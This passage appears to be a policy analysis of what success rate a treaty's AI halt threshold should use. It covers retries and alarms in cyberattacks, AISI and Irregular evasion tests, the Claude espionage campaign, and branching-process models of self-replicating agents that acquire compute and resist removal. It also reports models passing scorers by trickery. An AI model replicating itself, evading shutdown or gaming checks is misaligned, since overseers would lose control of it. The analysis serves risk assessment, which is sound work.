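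Task-to-task variation may grow with task length. Khanal and colleagues compared tasks that take a human 30 to 120 minutes with tasks of up to 5 minutes. For the strongest of their models, the variance in success rate between tasks was at least 2.37 times as large for the longer tasks. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because success rates cannot vary much between short tasks when a model completes nearly all of them. If the rest is real, retries on a single target will help least with the long tasks that a halt threshold is meant to address.

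### What several agents can do together

An attacker who is stuck with one model can switch to another. METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a rough idea of how much this could add. METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary "composite" agent that matches the best real agent on each task. On the full set of tasks, the composite had a 50% horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. The composite's horizon rose to 15 hours and 35 minutes when METR removed seven tasks that it thought might be faulty.

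METR did this to find the longest horizon its tasks could measure, and warned that the result is biased upward. It chose the winner for each task after seeing the scores, so lucky runs raised the result, and some of the winning runs may have involved cheating. METR also doubted that a real composite could come close to this level with one attempt per task, since nobody would know in advance which agent to use.

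Someone with several attempts does not need to know in advance which agent will succeed, because they can run every agent and keep whatever works. The composite's horizon is 3.7 times as long as that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That would be equal to about seven months of progress at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported. Because of the bias, this is best read as a generous estimate of what an attacker gains by switching between models. A halt threshold that inspectors apply to one model at a time would miss this gain.

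### When another attempt is worth having

Retries turn a low success rate into a high one only under four conditions. Someone must be able to recognise a success. Failed attempts must take few resources. A failure must not raise an alarm or use up the opportunity. The attempts must also differ enough that they don't all fail for the same reason.

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, but one good result in ten doesn't help a user who can't tell which one it is. Even METR's purpose-built scoring programs can be fooled. When METR treated runs in which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed by a trick as successes, the model's horizon rose from 2 hours and 42 minutes to 3 hours and 50 minutes.

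Results that pass an imperfect check are also less likely to be good when the agent is less reliable. Suppose a check accepts every good result and 20% of bad ones. If half of the agent's results are good, 83% of those that pass the check will be good. If only a tenth are good, the figure drops to 36%.

When attempts are independent, the average number needed for one success is $1/p$, which is 1.25 attempts at 80%, 2 at 50% and 10 at 10%. If computing time is the only cost, an agent with a 50% success rate therefore costs only 60% more per success than one with an 80% rate, a minor difference for a government or a criminal group with money to spend. This calculation does not hold for retries of one task, because the user may be paying for attempts that can never succeed and has to decide when to give up.

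Alarms change the calculation more than cost does. Let $a$ be the chance that a failure ends the whole operation, for example because the victim notices and closes the way in. The chance of succeeding before that happens, with unlimited independent attempts, is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,a}$$

| Chance that a failure ends the operation | Agent at 10% | Agent at 50% | Agent at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 99% | 99.8% |
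| 10% | 53% | 91% | 98% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% | 89% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% | 80% |

When only one failure in a hundred ends the operation, an agent that succeeds on 50% of attempts is practically as dangerous as one that succeeds on 80%, and an agent at 10% is only slightly less dangerous. If every failure ends the operation, the danger depends only on the single-attempt success rate. The reliability an attacker needs therefore depends largely on the target's defences, which no test of the agent will measure.

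Whether attempts differ enough depends on what the user changes between them. Running the same model with the same instructions mostly reproduces the first result, as the 83% figure shows, while a different model or target gives a better chance. METR's repeated runs may understate what a determined user could achieve, because each run starts from scratch, whereas a user would tell the agent what went wrong last time. But METR's success rate for a single attempt already includes some of that benefit, because the agent can test its program, see it fail and repair it within one run.

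### Success rates below 50%

Where all four conditions hold, even a 50% success rate may be more reliability than an attacker needs. An agent that succeeds against one target in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success across ten targets and a 90% chance across 22. For an attacker who does not mind which target is compromised, the relevant figure would be the 10% horizon.

On METR's success curve, the 10% horizon is $9^{1/\beta}$ times the 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.8, that factor is 15.6, so the 50% horizon of 27 hours in METR's latest results would imply a 10% horizon of about 420 hours, or more than ten working weeks. At the current doubling time, the 10% horizon reaches any given length about 14 months before the 50% horizon does. If a harm needs only one success in ten attempts, an agreement that cited only the 50% horizon would trigger a halt about 14 months late.

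The 420 hours are a projection from the curve, and METR's previous task set ended at about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with length in the same way beyond that. It could level off or become steeper, and METR's straight-line method would not detect the change. METR's longer November tasks should help, but timing one professional on one 420-hour task would take more than ten weeks of full-time work, and METR would need many such timings. The projection also depends heavily on the slope. The same model's 10% horizon would be 243 hours with a slope of 1 and about 1,050 hours with a slope of 0.6.

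False successes can also distort low success rates, just as broken tasks can distort very high ones. If a scorer wrongly passes 5% of failed runs, an agent that succeeds 5.3% of the time will appear to succeed 10% of the time, and nearly half of its recorded successes will be errors.

An agreement could guard against unreliable agents by setting a shorter limit on the 50% horizon, without measuring a 10% horizon. For instance, to stop development before agents had a one-in-ten chance of completing 100-hour tasks, the 50% limit would have to be about 6.4 hours if the slope were 0.8. For slopes between 0.6 and 1, the limit would range from 2.6 to 11 hours.

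## Cyberattacks: many targets and cheap failures

Cyberattacks are the clearest case for setting a halt threshold at a low success rate, because they often meet the conditions that make further attempts worthwhile. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made part of this argument in September 2026. He pointed out that attackers get a clear signal when an attack works, and that an attack that doesn't work may simply fail (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). A defender's mistake can take down the system they are protecting. The security company Airbus Protect (2026) made a similar point about an AI model that had completed 30% of its attempts at a simulated attack, saying that a 70% failure rate would be catastrophic in defence but that an attacker can view it differently.

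### Tests on simulated networks

The 30% figure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after their release. AISI builds simulated company networks that a model has to take over without human help. Taking over one of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, became the first model to do it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

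AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May. By December AISI had built a much harder network, Zero Energy, and published results from it in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Reported | Model | Network | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
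| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | none |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

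AISI concluded from three successes in ten attempts that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A rule requiring a halt at 50% success on The Last Ones would not have halted the April version, and an 80% rule would not have halted the May version either. But ten attempts is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed in three or fewer of them 17% of the time.

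Developers' own danger levels can also lack a specified success rate. Under one of OpenAI's two criteria, a model reaches "Critical", the top level for cyber risk, if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The criterion doesn't specify how often the model must succeed. AISI thinks its December results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this criterion.

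AISI meant its Zero Energy cyber test to last. It spent five months building the test, included no deliberate weak route, and followed many of the defensive practices it recommends to companies. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, the cost of a failed attempt would hardly matter to a criminal group.

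On this network, the choice between 50% and 80% would have made no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in November, succeeded in all twelve. An agent can usually either do a particular task or not, so the delay of 7 to 12 months between the 50% and 80% horizons need not appear on a single network. But AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Twelve successes in a row also don't quite establish 80% reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 80% would achieve them 7% of the time.

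### Task horizons for offensive security

Several groups have applied METR's method to cyberattack tasks. The first study, Peters's *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), used five existing sets of tasks that take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every 5 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, repeated this in 2026 with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had 50% horizons of roughly three hours, and horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

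Going from 6 minutes to three hours takes about five doublings, but the models in the two studies are only about eight months apart. That is far faster than either study's own trend, so much of the increase probably comes from how the researchers ran the tests. Peters later listed as a limitation in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that each model had only one attempt at each task.

The amount of computing each model may use also has a large effect. Lyptus limited its models to two million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. When it let GPT-5.3-Codex retry the tasks it had failed with a limit of ten million, the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. At Lyptus's doubling time, that increase equals about ten months of progress. Some of the gain may come simply from giving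 the model a second attempt at only the failed tasks. But AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar effect on simulated networks. Across seven models, each tenfold increase in computing brought roughly the same further gain, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can therefore get more reliable results by paying for more computing, so a treaty that cites a cyber horizon would have to state how much computing the test allows.

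AISI publishes its own horizons at 80% success. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months at both 50% and 80%, which supports the assumption that the two horizons grow at the same pace. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time at 80% had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend.

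The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of success rate. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, so its 80% horizon on AISI's tasks is probably above eight hours. However, AISI has few human times for the longest tasks and, because none is longer than 12 hours, cannot tell how quickly the model's reliability would fall beyond that. For METR's software tasks, the November 2026 figures imply an 80% horizon of only 2.7 to 6.8 hours for the best public models. AISI's tasks are narrower, each testing a particular skill in a self-contained setting. If the treaty had used AISI's tasks, an eight-hour limit at 80% success would probably have triggered a halt by May, but with METR's tasks it might still not have triggered one in November.

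### A campaign against 30 organisations

The best-documented case of a low success rate causing harm is an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Hackers whom Anthropic suspected of working for the Chinese state used its Claude model against around 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The AI carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign, and a small number of the attacks succeeded (The Decoder, *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack targeting 30 organizations*).

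If that small number was three, the success rate was 10%. The 27 failures did not reduce the value to the spies of what they took from the other three organisations. At a 10% success rate, an attacker who tries 30 independent targets has a 96% chance of getting into at least one.

A more reliable agent would have done more damage, but so would a longer list of targets. Out of 30 targets, an agent with a 10% success rate breaks into three on average, one with a 50% rate into 15, and one with an 80% rate into 24. The 10% agent would also average 24 break-ins if its users targeted 240 similar organisations. Even if every attempt cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median success on Zero Energy, the 240 attempts would cost about $40,000 in total. When attackers will take any victim, harm rises steadily with the success rate, without a jump at 50% or 80%.

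People did the remaining 10 to 20% of the campaign's work, so its success rate was not Claude's alone. A fully autonomous agent might have done worse. Anthropic noticed the campaign and disrupted it, but attackers can avoid that kind of supervision by running openly available models on their own machines. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), Martin reports the NCSC's finding that cheap open models and illegal resellers of access have helped drive an increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. The agency describes their tools as fast, exhaustive and cheap to run at scale, and these qualities make up for a low success rate.

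### What a failed intrusion costs

The NCSC also says that these tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may not be. An alarm at one victim matters little to an attacker with hundreds of possible targets, but it may end an operation against one particular organisation, because the defenders can remove the intruder, close the weakness and perhaps work out who was responsible.

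If attempts are independent and each failure has a chance $a$ of ending the operation, an attacker who wants a 90% chance of getting in eventually needs a success rate per attempt of

$$p = \frac{0.9\,a}{0.1+0.9\,a}$$

| Chance that a failure ends the operation | Success rate needed per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% |

If attempts on the same target tend to fail for the same reason, as METR's data suggest, the attacker needs a higher success rate than the table gives.

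Real defences vary widely. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) staged attacks on two organisations and published the results in August 2026. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that CISA's team got initial access to both. The water facility quickly isolated the intruders and shut the attempt down, while the government organisation did not act on its own alerts. Detection at the water facility only delayed the team, which went on to compromise both networks deeply, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). An authorised team can carry on after being caught, whereas real intruders may decide that the risk is too great.

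Detecting an attack doesn't always lead to the flaw being fixed, either. In April 2026 a criminal group called ShinyHunters breached Canvas, a platform for schools and universities, and exposed 8,800 educational organisations to data theft. Eight days later the group reused the same flaw because nobody had fixed it, according to Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk*.

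Most published tests provide little evidence about whether an AI agent can avoid detection. The Last Ones did not penalize models for setting off alerts, and Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to respond. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The models' perfect scores therefore show how reliably they can take over a network when they already have a foothold and nobody is trying to stop them.

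The security company Irregular did test for evasion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion it averaged 52%, against 51% for the older model. An operation that had to get past three independent obstacles of that kind would succeed about 14% of the time. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's view that the Astra models can defeat a hardened network, unless the two organisations mean different things by "hardened". The missing security team and the accidental head start on Zero Energy probably explain part of the disagreement.

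### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Attackers do some of their work before any contact with a target, when failures raise no alarm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence, separates two parts of that work, discovering a flaw in software and turning a known flaw into a working attack, called an exploit.

Epoch AI found a large and real jump in exploitation, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, but considered the practical gain in discovery unclear. Reports of new flaws rose sharply after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model, but spending on the search rose at the same time, as the summary on jc-aiwiki explains. More money buys more attempts, so the count could have risen even if the model was no more likely to find a flaw on each attempt. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues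 (2026) also put more weight on exploitation, writing in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that their greatest concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

When the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon, a seven-month lead is as long as the delay between them. A treaty that set its limit at 80% and relied on the 50% horizon for several months' warning could lose that warning with a single new model.

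Finding software flaws requires very little reliability, because a success is worth far more than a failed search costs. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* gives the example of Log4j, a widely used piece of software with a flaw that put millions of systems at risk in 2021. An agent that found one such flaw in a thousand searches would be valuable to an attacker.

A defender would benefit just as much, because they can search the same software and also try again. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 flaws with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). AISI spent two weeks searching a test copy of its own research platform with a range of models and fixed several real problems. If a model tends to find the same flaws each time, defenders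 who run it first can remove most of what an attacker with the same model would find, which is a good argument for giving defenders early access.

But attackers and defenders don't need the same reliability. A defender whose search catches 80% of 20 serious flaws leaves four, and an attacker may need only one. Defenders also have to install every repair before someone exploits the flaw, and Built In puts the average time from disclosure to exploitation at 12 hours by April 2026. Martin wrote *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) in early November. Linux kernel developers had just fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks three weeks later. It is too early to tell which side gains more, although Chismon expects attackers to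 have the advantage in the short term.

### Which level fits which harm

A threshold set at a success rate of 50% or lower fits theft, extortion and espionage against many poorly defended organisations. If the 2025 campaign is a guide, these attackers need a success rate closer to 10%. That campaign took place when the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was under three hours, so a threshold of eight hours or more cannot prevent this kind of attack and can only limit how much worse it gets.

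An even lower success rate suits the search for flaws in widely used software. But a low success rate is weaker evidence of danger here, because defenders benefit from the same searches. A halt would also deprive defenders of better models.

The 80% level fits a covert operation against one well-defended organisation, where a failure is likely to expose the attacker, but only if the test includes defenders who respond. GPT-6 Astra is far above 80% on networks that nobody is guarding and far below it on Irregular's evasion tests, so a horizon measured without defenders would trigger the halt too early for this harm. AISI plans to add active defences to its networks, which would give negotiators a more suitable measure. Even then, 80% may be too high for a government that can wait a year after a failure and try again by another route.

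## Self-replicating agents: when growth makes up for failed copies

Self-replication, as a harm, means that an agent obtains computing resources, runs copies of itself on them and keeps those copies running without human help. An agent that can break into computers could get resources that way, and each copy could then make its own attempts. METR described this danger in November 2024 as "rogue replication". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR's account with treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also draws on that account, and says such an agent has to earn money, acquire computers, install and maintain its copies, and adapt when security measures change.

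A person could release such an agent deliberately, or an agent could start copying itself unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found no evidence of models spontaneously trying this. Both cases require the same abilities, so a halt threshold based on capability would cover both.

Negotiators can't adopt the developers' own limits on autonomous replication. Anthropic's safety policy once listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's framework once tracked it as a risk category. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has since removed it from those triggers, and OpenAI no longer delays releases because of it.

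### When a line of copies dies out

Suppose a hypothetical agent makes $m$ attempts to copy itself and then stops. Each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, and every new copy behaves in the same way. Each agent then produces $mp$ copies on average, so each generation tends to be larger than the last if $mp$ is greater than 1.

Even a line that tends to grow can end early if the first few copies are unlucky. It dies out if every attempt by the original either fails or starts a line that itself dies out later. The probability of dying out, $s$, therefore satisfies

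$$s = (1-p+ps)^m$$

The correct value is the smallest solution between 0 and 1, a standard rule for branching processes that *EVOMAL* (2026) applies to coding agents.

| Attempts per copy | Success rate | Average successors | Chance that the line dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 6% |
| 4 | 50% | 2 | 9% |
| 10 | 20% | 2 | 16% |
| 20 | 10% | 2 | 18% |

If each copy makes two attempts to replicate and each attempt has a 50% chance of success, each copy replaces itself on average, but the number of copies drifts up and down until it reaches zero. Raising the success rate to 80% cuts the chance of dying out to 6%. Keeping the rate at 50% but allowing four attempts does nearly as much, so extra attempts can make up for low reliability. Even an agent that fails nine times out of ten has a good chance of spreading if every copy gets twenty attempts.

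Starting with more copies also makes extinction less likely. If each copy makes four attempts to replicate, each with a 50% chance of success, three independent lines would all die out less than one time in a thousand.

### Keeping a copy running

In that example, copies stop after making their attempts. Real copies would keep going until they ran out of money or somebody removed them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, allow for this in a deliberately simple model. In each round, every copy makes one attempt, a success adds $\kappa$ new copies on average, and a fraction $\mu$ of the existing copies disappears. If the copies work independently, the population grows when the success rate exceeds

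$$q_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\mu}{\kappa}$$

If a fifth of the copies disappear in each round and each success adds one copy, the agent needs a success rate above 20% for the number of copies to grow. If each success provides enough computing power for ten copies, the rate must exceed only 2%.

This makes copying look easy, but the loss rate also depends on the agent's ability. Staying in operation is a continuing task, and one failure can end a copy. Suppose that in each round a copy has a probability $r$ of keeping itself running and, separately, a probability $c$ of making one new copy. The line can survive only if the two add up to more than 100%, and its chance of dying out is then

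$$\frac{(1-c)(1-r)}{c\,r}$$

| Stays in operation each round | Makes a copy each round | Chance that the line dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 10% | 100% |
| 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 80% | 6% |
| 99% | 10% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% | 1% |

An agent can therefore be bad at copying itself and still spread if it is very good at staying in operation. But 99% reliability is hard to reach. On METR's success curve with a slope of 0.8, the 99% horizon is about 310 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about five minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. Many maintenance jobs are short, such as paying a bill or restarting a program, and the agent may get another chance before a failure shuts it down for good. Other mistakes leave no second chance. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that couldn't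 get its copy to start, suspected a conflict between programs, and shut down the program that was running its own model.

The length of a round matters as much as these percentages. Air and colleagues measured replication times of 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that lasted ten days would have time for 240 to 480 attempts, so even one success in 240 would be enough to replace it. However, the ten-day median covers intrusions in general, and a copy that keeps an expensive server busy around the clock is probably easier to notice than a person reading files.

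### What limits growth

Replication attempts take little computing power, but the resulting copies are expensive to keep running. Air and colleagues put the rent for an A100, a graphics chip that can run the smaller models they tested, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. A larger model needs two newer chips, which rent for $840 to $1,344 a week. An agent without stolen computers has to earn that money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which examines whether agents could fund themselves, cites one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would pay for one small copy at the low end of the price range. Each new copy would have to find its own customers.

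Stolen computers cost the agent no rent, but suitable ones are scarce. Few servers reachable from the internet have the necessary graphics chips, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. A growing population would also use up the easy targets, so later copies would succeed less often.

Because all the copies run the same model and success varies from task to task, one copy's failure is often a sign that the others will fail too. In the extreme case, an agent's method has an even chance of working everywhere or nowhere, so its average success rate is 50%. With four attempts per copy, the line of copies then has a 50% chance of dying out, compared with 9% if the attempts were independent. With two attempts per copy the chance is also 50%, whereas independent attempts would make extinction certain. Shared causes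 of failure therefore make extra attempts less valuable, but they can also allow a line with only two attempts per copy to survive.

Copies might also work together. When Crawley and Tanaka add cooperation to their model, the success rate rises slowly with the number of copies, so there is a critical population size above which the group grows. In their example, a group of 16 agents shrinks because it succeeds 10% of the time and needs 20% to grow, but a group of more than about 463 such agents would grow. Testing a single agent would not reveal this critical size, whatever success rate a treaty specified. However, the model assumes that computers never run short and that larger groups are no easier to detect. It is meant to guide experiments, not to estimate how close current systems are to the critical size.

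### What the experiments counted

AISI's test set, RepliBench, splits replication into 20 families of tasks. They cover obtaining money and computers, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the model elsewhere and keeping it there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, measured by pass@10 (at least one success in ten attempts). If attempts were independent, a 7% success rate on single runs would be enough to score above 50%.

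The UK AI Security Institute later tracked 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute normally ran each task ten times, and these figures appear to be averages over single runs. However, they describe separate skills, and an agent with a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time if the stages were independent. The models were also weakest at the later stages, copying themselves onto new computers and keeping access to them.

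Researchers at Fudan University tested the whole process, from the instruction to a working copy. In their 2024 study, two openly available models had to start a second copy of themselves on the same machine. The follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models that had to copy themselves into a separate computing environment, using login details they were given. In 2026, Air and colleagues withheld the login details, so the agents had to break into the target first.

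| Study | Model | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 10 | Single runs |
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Qwen2.5 72B | 9 of 10 | Single runs |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | 32 models | 11 models | At least one success in ten runs |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | The two best models | 70% each | Single runs |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | Single runs, without refusals |
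| Air and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | Single runs, without refusals |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | Single runs, without refusals |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | Single runs, without refusals |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3.5 122B | 9 of 47 | Single runs, without refusals |

The 2025 Fudan study reports that 11 of 32 systems can replicate, counting any system that succeeded at least once in ten runs. Success rates among those 11 were as low as 10%. This measure is reasonable for the growth argument, since a 10% success rate can be enough for growth, but it tends to miss weak systems. A system with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten runs 11% of the time.

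Ten runs are also too few to tell whether a line would survive. If every copy made two attempts, a line with a true success rate of 90% would have a 1% chance of dying out. But a model with a true rate of 60% would succeed in nine or more of ten runs about 5% of the time, and its line would have a 44% chance of dying out.

The 2026 results leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and including those runs lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%. The commercial models have no access to their own weights, so they installed an openly available model instead of copying themselves. This still matters for a treaty because a strong agent could spread a weaker one, but the copies would not have the strong agent's success rate.

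Only the openly available models produced copies that went on to attack on their own. Qwen3.5 122B succeeded in 19% of runs from the original machine, 9% from a first-generation copy and 6% from a second-generation copy. At those rates, an agent would need about 5, 11 and 16 attempts respectively to replace itself. The targets were different each time, so the decline doesn't prove that the copies were getting worse. Qwen3.6 27B spread through a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It had succeeded in 33% of its single runs, a rate at which three successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. The chain is good evidence that repeated copying is possible, but a single chain is not good evidence of how often it works.

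Retries would help some of these models more than others. Air and colleagues attribute most late failures to file transfers that took too long or to the agent running out of working memory, and a new attempt might well avoid both. GPT-5.1 failed 85 times in a row, which looks more like a lack of ability.

The task horizon would have predicted these results poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, about what METR's success curve predicts for a task that takes a human 70 minutes. On the same curve, Claude Opus 4.5 should have succeeded at such a task about three quarters of the time, but it succeeded only 16% of the time. The two models came out about three months apart, and between them the success rate on this test passed both 50% and 80%.

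All of this evidence is about making a copy, and very little of it is about staying in operation afterwards. The targets in the 2026 study were simple and had no defensive software, and the agent already had their addresses. A test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) is closer to what a treaty would need, because an automated process keeps shutting down the services that the agent has deployed.

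### METR's case for reliability

When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it took a less alarming view of replication than the growth argument suggests. It judged that agents on the existing trend were unlikely to be able to acquire, maintain and defend the resources they would need. METR said an agent hiding from police and fraud investigators would need "significant robustness and reliability" in operations much more complex than METR's test tasks. It also pointed out that agents did worse in messy settings than on its tests. Some could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a party.

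Part of that judgement is now out of date. METR estimated that an expert would need more than 20 hours to set up a language model so that it keeps running through hardware failures, and gave this as one example of a task too long for the agents it had in mind. The best public models' 50% horizons have since passed 20 hours. An agent also needs to solve such a problem only once, because it can pass the finished program on to its copies.

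The part about opponents has held up better, since even GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on Irregular's evasion tests. If a copy had to pass one such obstacle each round to keep running, it would also have to make a new copy in more than 48% of rounds for its line to have any chance of lasting. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined agents inside four AI companies, similarly found that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make them highly robust. METR expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

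Growth can make up for poor reliability when defenders find copies one at a time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that copies which are better at hiding or earning money would outcompete the rest, so the population could become more reliable without a new model. But growth doesn't help against a loss that hits every copy at once, such as a software update that closes the route they all use, or a detection method that cloud companies share. If defenders had a 20% chance each month of removing all the copies at once, a population of any size would have a 7% chance of lasting a year. To survive such a loss, some copies would have to notice the change and adapt in time, which takes the reliability METR describes.

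METR's argument is therefore stronger for a large population that lasts for years against an organised response, while the growth argument is stronger for a short outbreak on poorly guarded machines. A threshold meant to prevent outbreaks should use a success rate of 50% or lower, because even a 10% success rate can sustain growth. The 80% horizon is more relevant to a lasting population, but it measures whether an agent finishes a task once. Negotiators would learn more from a test that measures the share of copies still running after defenders have spent several weeks trying to remove the agent.

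## Automated AI research: the cost of checking the work

An agent that can do AI research can help build its successor, and a better successor can do the research faster. People often propose a halt because this feedback could produce much more capable systems before anyone knows how to control them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how far the company's researchers already relied on agents. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself, and that it could not assume safety work would keep pace. At the same time, its chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

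A failed experiment uses up computing power and the time of whoever has to notice and repair the failure, but there is no defender to respond to it. The dispute over 50% and 80% is mostly about how much human time it takes to notice and repair failures.

### Where failures matter little

Most new ideas in AI research don't improve anything, even when a good researcher tests them properly. If one idea in 50 works, an agent that carries out 80% of its experiments correctly needs about 63 experiments for each improvement, and an agent at 50% needs 100. A lab that expects to discard nearly all of its results can accept the difference. It can run each experiment in isolation with a fixed amount of compute, so a failure damages nothing else, and one large improvement can justify hundreds of failures.

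A lab doesn't need to read most of its agents' failed attempts, because many results come with a score, such as how well a new model predicts text or how fast a rewritten program runs. The lab can set twenty agents to work on one problem and keep the best answer. Models are also easiest to train on tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI warns that tasks whose results are harder to verify may not have seen the same acceleration as programming and mathematics, and Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as one such task. Agents are therefore probably improving fastest on the parts of research where failed attempts matter least.

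In October 2026, OpenAI researchers' agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of the researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

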